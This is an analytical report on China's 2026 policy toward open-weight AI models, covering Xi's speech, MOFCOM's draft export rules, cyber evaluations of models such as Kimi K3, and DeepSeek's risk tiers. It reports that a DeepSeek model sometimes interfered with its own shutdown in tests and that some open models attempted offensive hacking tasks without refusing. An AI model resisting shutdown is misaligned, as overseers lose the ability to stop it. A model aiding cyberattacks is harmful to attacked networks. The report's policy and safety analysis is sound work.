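Many analysts expected new rules however they interpreted the speech. In the DigiChina collection, Schaefer predicted more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what providers may release, both "in the immediate future". Schaefer based this partly on Xi's call for laws and monitoring. But Xi had made much the same call in April 2025, and Chinese companies kept publishing their models for more than a year afterward, so the reported talks at MOFCOM were better evidence for the prediction.

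On the podcast, Schaefer guessed that Chinese regulators, who usually look for a way to satisfy conflicting interests, might delay the release of model weights. Customers could use a new model on its developer's servers at once, but the weights would appear only after a security assessment or with a licence. K3's weights came eleven days after the model, though there is no evidence that regulators asked Moonshot to wait.

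MOFCOM had two lists that could serve this purpose. The dual-use list covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and the ministry uses it to license rare earth exports. The other is the export catalogue, which China had used to stop an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology. Adding model weights to either list would let officials decide release by release, but Schaefer called this "a terrible pathway". Rare earth licences had run late even when the buyer, the seller, the ministry and China's top leaders all wanted the deal to go through. MOFCOM also knows little about AI safety, so it would need a safety test developed by someone else.

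Schaefer cited China's rules on sending data abroad as an example of what can go wrong. Regulators were supposed to approve only safe exports, but nobody had told them what "safe" meant. Officials stopped approving applications because none of them wanted the blame for a security breach, and the backlog lasted two and a half years. European officials eventually raised it with Xi. This precedent is less encouraging than the 2023 AI rules but more relevant, because it also concerned files leaving the country. Lily Ottinger similarly predicted on ChinaTalk that "evaluate first, release later" would turn into "endless evaluation".

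It was also unclear who would do the testing. Triolo thought the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, was perhaps the most capable candidate, but found little public evidence that it could demand access to a company's unreleased model or that its findings would bind a regulator. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

Cheung and Wang went further on 13 August, writing that Beijing was "converging" on tiered rules much like those Chen Bing had proposed in May. Another legal scholar they cited, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, was explaining the reasoning behind tiered rules to a general audience. "Converging"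 was too strong a word for a discussion among scholars and state media, since Cheung and Wang conceded that the idea had not reached legislation.

*Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) suggested only that limits "may now be necessary". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said that both governments had signalled plans to rein in such models, but no Chinese official had publicly confirmed any such plan.

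Loke disagreed with Webster about the speech and took it as Xi's clearest statement yet of a long-term commitment to openness. That commitment covered know-how and infrastructure as well as models, and Loke thought it "almost beside the point" whether Chinese companies kept publishing weights. Loke considered a blanket ban unlikely and expected officials to explore risk tiers, pre-release testing, disclosure and post-release monitoring. Schaefer expected something similar, so the disagreement over what Xi meant had little effect on what people thought would happen.

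### Why Xi would recommend what ministries might limit

Anyone who thinks the balance between openness and control was undecided has to explain why Xi publicly endorsed open source while MOFCOM was discussing limits on it, when he could have left open source unmentioned.

Xi may have been signalling to people inside China. Sheehan noted that people across the Chinese system quote Xi's words to win regulatory fights and research grants, so officials who opposed limits could now quote him against MOFCOM. If Xi had meant to end the discussion, the ministry would probably have dropped its consultations, but Trivium China reported on 25 July that they were continuing.

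Xi may also have been signalling to companies. Ottinger thought that he was reassuring developers who feared a crackdown, while Aqib Zakaria, a colleague at ChinaTalk, thought he was warning those who wanted to close their models. On 19 July, two days after the speech, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, after keeping those of Qwen 3.7 private. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* attributed this to Xi's call for openness. But Moonshot had just drawn worldwide attention with K3, which gave Alibaba a commercial reason to follow. A warning is also hard to reconcile with the statement from the chair of the conference's governance meeting, which supported open source but told governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property.

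Another possibility is that Xi was speaking mainly to foreigners, but officials also praised open-source AI at home, which they would have had little reason to do if the message were only for foreign audiences. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk compared the speech with Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as open for business. Within weeks of the Davos speech, Beijing was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile-defence system. On 31 July 2026, a spokesman for the state planning agency, Jiang Yi, praised the trillion-parameter open-source models from DeepSeek and Moonshot at a press conference in China, according to a weekly digest from a Chinese industrial-security research centre. Jiang then promised to speed up work on an AI law and to manage the "dynamic balance" between development and security. Officials from the same agency had attended MOFCOM's meetings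 about limits.

The simplest explanation is that Xi was repeating a routine phrase. This requires no special motive and fits the near-identical wording of earlier documents. The Strategist noted that Xinhua had used the phrase in March for the design of AI chips, and argued that it was vague enough for Beijing to drop open models without dropping the slogan. But a routine phrase would appear in speeches whatever Beijing was planning, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about Beijing's plans for model weights.

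Xi's endorsement may also have been consistent with the reported limits. He did not say that companies should publish their best models, and Reuters' sources had spoken of limits only on the most advanced ones. Tang Jie of Z.ai had argued in the *People's Daily* in May 2025 that China's AI industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs". Lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their models. Graylin thought that the labs might not know about the plans, that officials might disagree, or that the limits might be narrower than a general move to closed weights. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai probably knew about the plans, since they had reportedly attended the talks.

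A combination of routine wording and narrow limits seems most likely. This supports Webster's claim that the speech settled nothing, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing had not decided, because Xi could have given the same speech if he had already approved limits and was waiting to announce them. Webster had also doubted that official support was permanent well before the Shanghai speech. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, found "no guarantee it will continue". The best evidence of indecision is the Financial Times report that regulators were still weighing the industry's comments four days after the speech.

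Webster was also uneasy about asking why Beijing has not stopped open releases, because the question assumes that Beijing should have wanted to. Webster compared it to American scholars spending decades asking why China had not become a democracy. The comparison is fair as a warning against waiting for a crackdown that may never come. But by July 2026 there were reports of meetings about limits, so the question was no longer based only on foreign theories about how Chinese leaders think.

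A published rule would be much better evidence of Xi's intent than more speeches. If he meant to protect open models, the rule should exempt published weights or make licences easy to get. If his words were mainly for foreign audiences, the rule could restrict downloads abroad but not in China.

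## What the October 2026 draft export rules mean for open models

China's commerce and science ministries published draft export rules on 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech. Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The largest Chinese models would become restricted technology, which companies can export only with a licence. But the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) promised to grant the licence almost at once to developers who want to publish a restricted model's weights. Open releases could therefore continue, but MOFCOM would control the procedure.

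### How the export catalogue works

The catalogue has two parts. Technologies in the prohibited part may not leave the country under any circumstances. The restricted part is much longer, and other regulations, not the catalogue, explain how officials decide what may leave, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). An exporter ordinarily applies to MOFCOM, which has 30 working days to review the application with the science ministry. If they approve, the exporter signs a contract with the foreign customer and then applies for the export licence.

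An open release has no foreign customer or contract, so the ministries needed a different arrangement for it if they wanted to list large models.

The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In July 2025 they added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium and gallium, and removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). CSET saw the battery items as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field. The AI items suggest that officials now think Chinese labs also have technology worth protecting.

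Researchers have called the ministries' management of the catalogue "weak", according to a Trivium China recap reposted by Personal Learnings. In the recap's summary, they found the system opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic. They wanted a three-part test, modelled on American practice, for deciding what to list. If they are right that the system is slow, MOFCOM would have to work much faster than usual to license open models on request.

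### A draft for comment and a duty already in force

The proposed additions have no legal force until the ministries adopt a final catalogue, and the ministries could still change any of the thresholds or exemptions before then. The public could comment from 16 October to 15 November, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). MOFCOM gave no date for the final version when it announced the draft. The previous revision took more than six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final catalogue in July. At that pace, this one would be final in about May 2027.

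The other part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export on MOFCOM's online system. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 printed MOFCOM's answers to questions about the announcement in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). An exporter has to register when it:

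- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad
- licenses a technology held in China for use abroad
- passes to a foreign owner or controller
- does anything else that MOFCOM specifically tells it to register.

Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. MOFCOM said it wanted to learn what companies were exporting and to guard against potential risks.

Registration is a filing, not a licence. As MOFCOM's answers are worded, even technologies on the proposed prohibited list need only registration for now, but it would be risky for a company to rely on that.

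The triggers closely match the Manus affair. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, published in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, argued that the case had pushed Beijing to make its AI export controls systematic. Under the draft, a startup that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to a foreign company, as Manus did, would have to register the change of control even if it had never published a model. The draft therefore also addresses the loss of companies and know-how, which has little to do with open weights.

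### What the draft restricts and what it bans

A large model's core technology counts as restricted if it meets any one of three conditions, according to Rong:

- Training the model took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same one the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set in January 2025 for controls on model weights. Those controls applied only to models with unpublished weights. The Trump administration dropped the framework four months later.

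The ranking condition is the hardest to apply. As Rong describes it, it doesn't specify a leaderboard, and a model can be third on a coding benchmark and fifteenth on a general one. A model's rank also depends on its competitors, so a model could be restricted in October and unrestricted in December without changing. A fixed size limit goes out of date because a model that is unusually large today will be ordinary next year. MOFCOM promised to adjust the list and remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

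A model of any size can also be controlled because of its training data. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from the commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, lists this first among the draft's concerns. A model that provides services after training on China's "important data" would be restricted, and one trained on "core data" would be prohibited. Both are categories in Chinese data law. Core data is the more sensitive and covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. A model that a power company trained on secret grid data might be covered, while a general model trained on public web pages probably would not be.

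In the draft, the words "core" and "important" describe the data, not the models. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the analyst Zhao Qiuyan said that "core large models" were prohibited and "important large models" restricted, which could be misread as a ban on China's best models.

The draft also covers AI items that affect open models less directly. It would restrict agent technology that can, for example, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. It would prohibit agent technology built specifically or mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would also restrict some chip-design technology and the fast connections inside large computing clusters.

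Two items on cybersecurity could matter most in the long run. The draft rules would restrict AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities and prohibit AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. A strong general-purpose model may be able to do both. In its answers, MOFCOM did not explain whether the ban covers only specialised tools or also general models that can write effective malware. This matters because a developer can get a licence for a restricted technology but not for a prohibited one. Under the broader interpretation, officials could block an open release without changing the promise of automatic licences.

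### How the draft treats openness

MOFCOM treated openness as a reason for leniency. Its answers sort the ways of taking a Chinese model abroad roughly as follows:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves a model online that it has already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Sells access through an API, website, app or online software | Not an export of the technology |
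| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the technology |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Exports a prohibited technology | Banned |

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who queries a server in Beijing receives an answer but no weights, so no restricted technology has left. In June, the US Commerce Department took the opposite approach and treated access to Anthropic's models as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, suggested that the distinction between access and transfer could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing watched transfers of sensitive technology more closely.

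The draft is also milder than the July reports suggested. It offers automatic licences for publishing weights and for having chips made abroad, both of which regulators had reportedly considered limiting.

Companies may have persuaded the ministries not to impose stricter limits. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept changing the AI items since a first draft some months earlier, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian is state-linked and has an interest in presenting the process as consultative, but the change from the July reports also supports the lawyers' description.

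According to the same article, officials began working on export controls for AI in the first half of 2026, before Xi recommended open source to the world in Shanghai. They continued after his speech, so they evidently did not take it as an instruction to stop.

MOFCOM drew on Xi's Shanghai speech to justify the draft rules. Its first reason for the AI items was to keep the technology "secure and controllable", and its spokesperson mentioned "inherent and secondary risks" and keeping AI under human control, all phrases from the speech. Its second reason was to 鼓励开源开放、合作共享 ("encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing"), which repeats Xi's wording exactly. The ministry backed this aim with a specific benefit, the automatic licence. Webster had argued in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. The draft goes some way towards a decision, since it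 favours openness for now but leaves officials free to change their minds.

The draft also fits Cheung and Wang's August claim that Beijing was converging on tiered rules. Xinhua described it as a "tiered and categorized management approach". But Chen Bing's proposal in May would have required a security assessment for frontier technology, and MOFCOM mentioned no such assessment for open releases.

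### Easier terms for WAICO members

MOFCOM promised "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. This is the first material advantage of membership to appear in a Chinese export rule, and it supports the view that China is offering other states an alternative to American AI.

The promise of extra support means little for open weights, since a developer in any country could download them under the same automatic licence. It could matter for closed models. Suppose Kazakhstan's government wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers so that citizens' data stay in the country. The model's developer would need an ordinary licence, and MOFCOM might approve it faster because Kazakhstan, unlike Germany, belongs to WAICO. But MOFCOM did not say what the support would include, and it could be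 no more than sympathetic consideration of the application.

The promise is also hard to reconcile with the official defence of the draft. Yuyuan Tantian contrasted the draft with American policy, which it accused of dividing the world into camps and treating countries differently. MOFCOM insisted that the revision was not aimed at any country. But giving better terms to members of an organisation that China founded also treats countries differently, even if it singles out none for worse treatment.

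### Kimi K3 and an imaginary successor

Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which exceeds the size limit of 2 trillion. Meeting one condition is enough to restrict a model, so K3 would count as restricted if Moonshot had never published it.

Its training compute is probably well below the limit. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

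Active parameters are the ones the model uses on each token. Reading a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. In training, correcting the model's errors takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per active parameter per token.

K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. If almost all its parameters are in the experts, about 2.8 trillion × 16/896, or 50 billion, are active. The true figure is somewhat higher because some parts of the model are always in use. For illustration, assume that Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens:

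6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴

This is about a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. With the same active parameters, Moonshot would have needed more than 330 trillion tokens to reach it. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. That can add a good deal of computation, but it would take a lot of it to multiply the total by eleven and reach the threshold.

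If K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters on every token, the same calculation would give about 5 × 10²⁶, or five times the limit. Its sparse design, which saves Moonshot computing power, therefore keeps it under the compute threshold, but the draft rules still cover K3 because it exceeds the size threshold. The ranking condition would probably have covered it too, since Moonshot reported in July that only two of the other models it tested outperformed K3.

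None of this affects K3 now, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. Anyone can keep downloading it.

Suppose Moonshot trains a successor of the same size. It would need no licence to sell access through its API, and an automatic licence to post the weights publicly. Giving the weights privately to a single German cloud company would require an ordinary licence, with a full review, so it would be easier for Moonshot to release the model to everyone than to share it with one known customer.

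Export controls are usually stricter on public release than on transfers to a known customer, who can make promises about use. The draft does the reverse, which makes little sense as a safeguard against misuse. It makes more sense if officials want Chinese models to spread and mainly worry about private deals that give valuable technology to a foreign rival. This is the draft's strongest support for Schaefer's view that Beijing sees a strategic gain in open models.

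If Moonshot gives cloud partners the files for its next model early so that they can host it from the day of release, that private transfer might need an ordinary licence, even though publishing them a week later would not.

钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, above the limit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong placed it in the global top ten, which would also bring it under the rules. Both would be exempt to the extent that their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

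Most downloads of Chinese models are of small Qwen models, which fall far below these limits. The rules would not affect a Ugandan developer who builds on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, unless Alibaba had trained it on important or core data. The dispute over the draft is therefore about the strongest open models, which have fewer users but matter most to companies that want an alternative to closed American models.

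### How automatic is an automatic licence?

Some critics took the 2-trillion limit to mean the end of large open models from China. The strongest Chinese open models had already passed that size, and their successors were likely to be bigger. Two weeks before the draft appeared, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable. Yuyuan Tantian acknowledged on 22 October that investors and foreign policy researchers were asking whether China was about to end AI exports.

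The alarm was hard to reconcile with the draft's text. On the evening the draft came out, 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) already reported that past open releases were exempt and that future ones would get automatic licences. Nathan Lambert and others argued that the rules' effect therefore depended entirely on how automatic the licences would be.

Under World Trade Organization rules on imports, a licence is automatic if officials grant it in every case. MOFCOM's promise for these exports is slightly weaker. It said that automatic licensing and similar measures would "basically achieve" (基本实现) a system in which companies can export technology as soon as they report it. "Basically" may be routine official wording, or it may leave officials room to block a few releases.

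To license a new model, MOFCOM would have to establish that it isn't prohibited, which means finding out whether it was trained on core data and perhaps what kind of malicious code it can write. Officials can issue a licence in minutes if they accept the developer's word, but if they want proof, somebody has to examine the training data or test the model, and the licence is no longer automatic. MOFCOM has not explained which it intends. The Dacheng lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that their main concern now was getting clearer operating instructions.

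China has been slow to approve rare earth and data exports, as Schaefer pointed out in July, and officials who are unsure what counts as "core data" or "malicious code" could stall in the same way. But the data rules required officials to judge each application. An automatic licence is supposed to spare them that, so issuing one carries less personal risk for them.

### The first registrations

Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations, which covered both open releases and licensing for use abroad. The account added that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual," in the translation quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

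MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, confirmed its registration in a notice to the stock exchange on 23 October, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *MINIMAX：已完成模型开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The notice is better evidence than the state-linked account, since listed companies can be penalised for misleading investors. It also clarifies whether publishing weights requires registration. MOFCOM's list of triggers does not mention publishing weights by name, but MiniMax registered for it, presumably because an open licence allows foreigners to use technology held in China.

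Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the duty took effect, so the interim rules did not stop Chinese companies from publishing near-frontier models.

ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) overstated the registrations by calling them an "approval". A company that registers tells MOFCOM what it plans to do, and officials need only accept the form. They will not have to issue an automatic licence until the final catalogue takes effect. State media also had reason to publicise two quick successes but not to mention a company that was still waiting.

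Some people in the industry welcomed the process. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of a startup that sells AI to foreign businesses said that small companies had long had to guess at the legal limits and had often been overcautious as a result. An analyst at a Chinese brokerage said that legal risk had been holding foreign customers back, and that they might now trust Chinese models more. Both spoke anonymously and had something to gain from calm markets, but the founder's point is reasonable, because companies can plan around a written threshold more easily than around officials' unpredictable decisions.

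### What the state gains even if it always says yes

Even if MOFCOM granted every licence for an open release within an hour, it would still learn about the releases in advance. The ministry already knew something about MiniMax's plans, because the company's registration covered several models it had not yet published. Over a year, officials would learn from such filings which companies were about to publish large models, and would have time to ask questions.

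Officials could already stop a release informally, but a company that ignored them would not obviously be breaking a law. Once the catalogue lists large models, publishing one without a licence would breach export law, and officials could stop a release by not answering the licence application. They would not have to announce a ban or explain themselves to foreign governments that had heard Xi recommend open source.

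MOFCOM and the science ministry could also tighten the rules without new legislation, because they decide what goes into the catalogue and which exports qualify for easier treatment. If a Chinese lab trained a model that officials considered too dangerous to release, the ministries could move models of that kind from automatic to ordinary review. Developers know this, and some might delay a release or remove a capability to avoid prompting stricter review. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had done so out of caution or for commercial reasons.

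Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Publication is one, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and the draft requires a licence at that point. But officials who issue a licence without examining the model cannot tell whether it is dangerous. Although MOFCOM talks about loss of control, the draft gives it no way to identify the dangerous open models it could block.

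*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, states in its summary that Beijing was not shutting off the outflow but "is making clear that it can". This describes the draft fairly. A foreign company that relies on Chinese open models can keep the ones it has already downloaded, but its access to the next large one would depend on MOFCOM approving an application. MOFCOM has promised to approve such applications but could one day leave them unprocessed.

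## Whether security risks and costs are ending open releases

Even if MOFCOM approves every application, Chinese developers could choose to stop publishing weights. In the DigiChina collection, Schaefer gave two reasons people had begun to expect this: training frontier models is expensive, which tempts companies to keep them closed and sell access, and publishing weights becomes riskier as models get stronger. Both pressures grew in the second half of 2026 and have changed how Chinese companies release their best models, but the companies were still publishing or promising the weights in early December.

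### What developers released after the speech

The main releases came from five developers:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 27 July |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | By 19 July | By 17 August |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | By 21 August | By October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | September | By early December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October | 4 November |
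| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 3 December | Promised after safety tests |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | By 4 December | By 4 December |

In *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware*, Paul (2026) compared M4 with rival open models, including DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3. The table lists flagships with well over 2 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 and M4, alongside DeepSeek's smallest model, V4.1 Flash, and Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion. A company can release a small model openly while keeping its best one private, so the flagships are a better test of whether open releases are ending.

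None of the flagships in the table is permanently closed so far. Releases were less open in the first half of the year, when Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API and kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 private. ByteDance, which is not in the table, had also closed its flagship by July.

But companies now tend to release the weights after they start selling access to the model. Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before anyone could download it. K3.1 Pro went on sale in October and its weights followed in November, and MiniMax expects M4's weights to take weeks. In July, Schaefer guessed that regulators might require this sequence, with a security assessment in between. MiniMax has adopted something similar without any public order.

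### How dangerous the open models have become

Most public evidence on danger is about cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together while it was available only as a service. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model tries to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and its score depends on how far it gets. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

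The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole chain once, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

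An attacker cares less about the average than about whether any attempt works. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

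The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They did not need to do this for K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

China's lag behind the closed models depends on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. A full run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable Claude models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $1.19 a run but did not get as far.

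In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open and closed models on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

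Even if the gap between open and closed models holds steady, open models become more dangerous as closed ones do. In the spring of 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. By the end of the year, an open model had caught up with that generation. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither model completed the hardest one.

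In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreigners, including Mythos 5. RANE's claim in July that GLM-5.2 was almost as proficient as Mythos was premature, but by November anyone with enough hardware could download a Chinese model that did as well as Mythos 5 on these tests.

There is less public evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

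### Which risks would move Beijing

Webster expected Beijing to limit open releases only when security risks it could not reduce outweighed the economic and reputational benefits.

Webster thought political dissent was unlikely to trigger an end to open releases, mainly because the state controls the big platforms. His other reasons were that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, and that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. And if discontent were widespread enough to overwhelm state repression, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

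The hardware argument is the weakest of these, because a dissident can write leaflets with a small model on a laptop. But the dissident would still have to distribute them, and distribution is what the state controls most. Beijing has also tolerated capable small Chinese models for years.

Webster thought cyberattacks were a much more likely reason for controls, and he compared the blame China might face for one to the recriminations over the Covid pandemic. He still thought Beijing might act later than outsiders expected, because China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage. A model is also only one part of an attack. Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do by giving it to skilled security experts with enormous computing resources, and few attackers have both that skill and that much computing power.

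That last argument has weakened. The simulated networks are meant to measure how much of an expert's work a model can do alone, and the open models keep getting further through them. An attacker still needs money for computing and a way into the network, but less skill than before.

Webster also asked whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. Moonshot released one, K3.1 Pro, that was as capable by AISI's measure, and nobody stopped it. Beijing may have decided to accept this level of risk. Officials may also not have known how capable the model was, because AISI's results came five weeks after the weights were released and the interim export rules require registration, not a safety test. The release is therefore weaker evidence of their tolerance for risk than it first appears.

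A biological or chemical danger could change leaders' minds faster. Webster suggested that a demonstration, which he hoped would happen in a laboratory, might get their attention. Even then, instead of banning open releases, they could require developers to leave dangerous information out of the training data or train models to refuse certain requests. Leaving the information out should work better for open-weight models, since users can undo refusals.

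If officials plan to wait for trouble to appear first in the United States, they could also respond with specific safeguards instead of a ban. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop open releases of the most advanced models while allowing others. Waiting works only if the gap between the countries lasts and Americans notice the problem and talk about it. Based on AISI's December result, Beijing would have had about five months' warning.

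### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

Chinese companies began setting their own limits before the government did. On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy. American developers had recently taken similar steps, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business news service Yicai (刘, 2026). OpenAI had described pausing some of its training to meet safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. About a week before DeepSeek published the summary, the Chinese AI-safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model sometimes interfered with its own shutdown in tests, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

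DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Its testers examine both what a model can do and what it tends to do, because a model that can deceive people may not try to. They also test how well the model's safeguards work.

DeepSeek then decides separately whether to offer the model through its website and API and whether to publish the weights. Downloaded weights do not include the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company tests every model it plans to publish with the filters off.

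In each risk area, the company compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that people can use only through controlled services. The result puts it in one of three tiers, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) described in English:

| Tier | Ability in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
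| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

A red line is a level of risk the company has decided not to accept. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explained that the tiers apply to each risk area, not to general ability. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore reach L3 if it were unusually good at biology.

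Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called V5 that is excellent at programming. In tests without filters, it is better at cyberattacks than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight reference, but worse than the best closed models. In the other three areas, it is worse than the best open models. V5 is then rated L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for the rest.

DeepSeek could approve V5 for its API first, with filters against hacking requests. To publish the weights, it would have to analyse how close V5's cyber abilities came to a red line, reduce the risk where it could, and get the ethics committee's approval. It would also consider a staged release, ChinaTechNews reported, and would explain in V5's public documentation which risks it had assessed and why it had released the model. If the remaining risk was too high, DeepSeek could postpone the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability,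 according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

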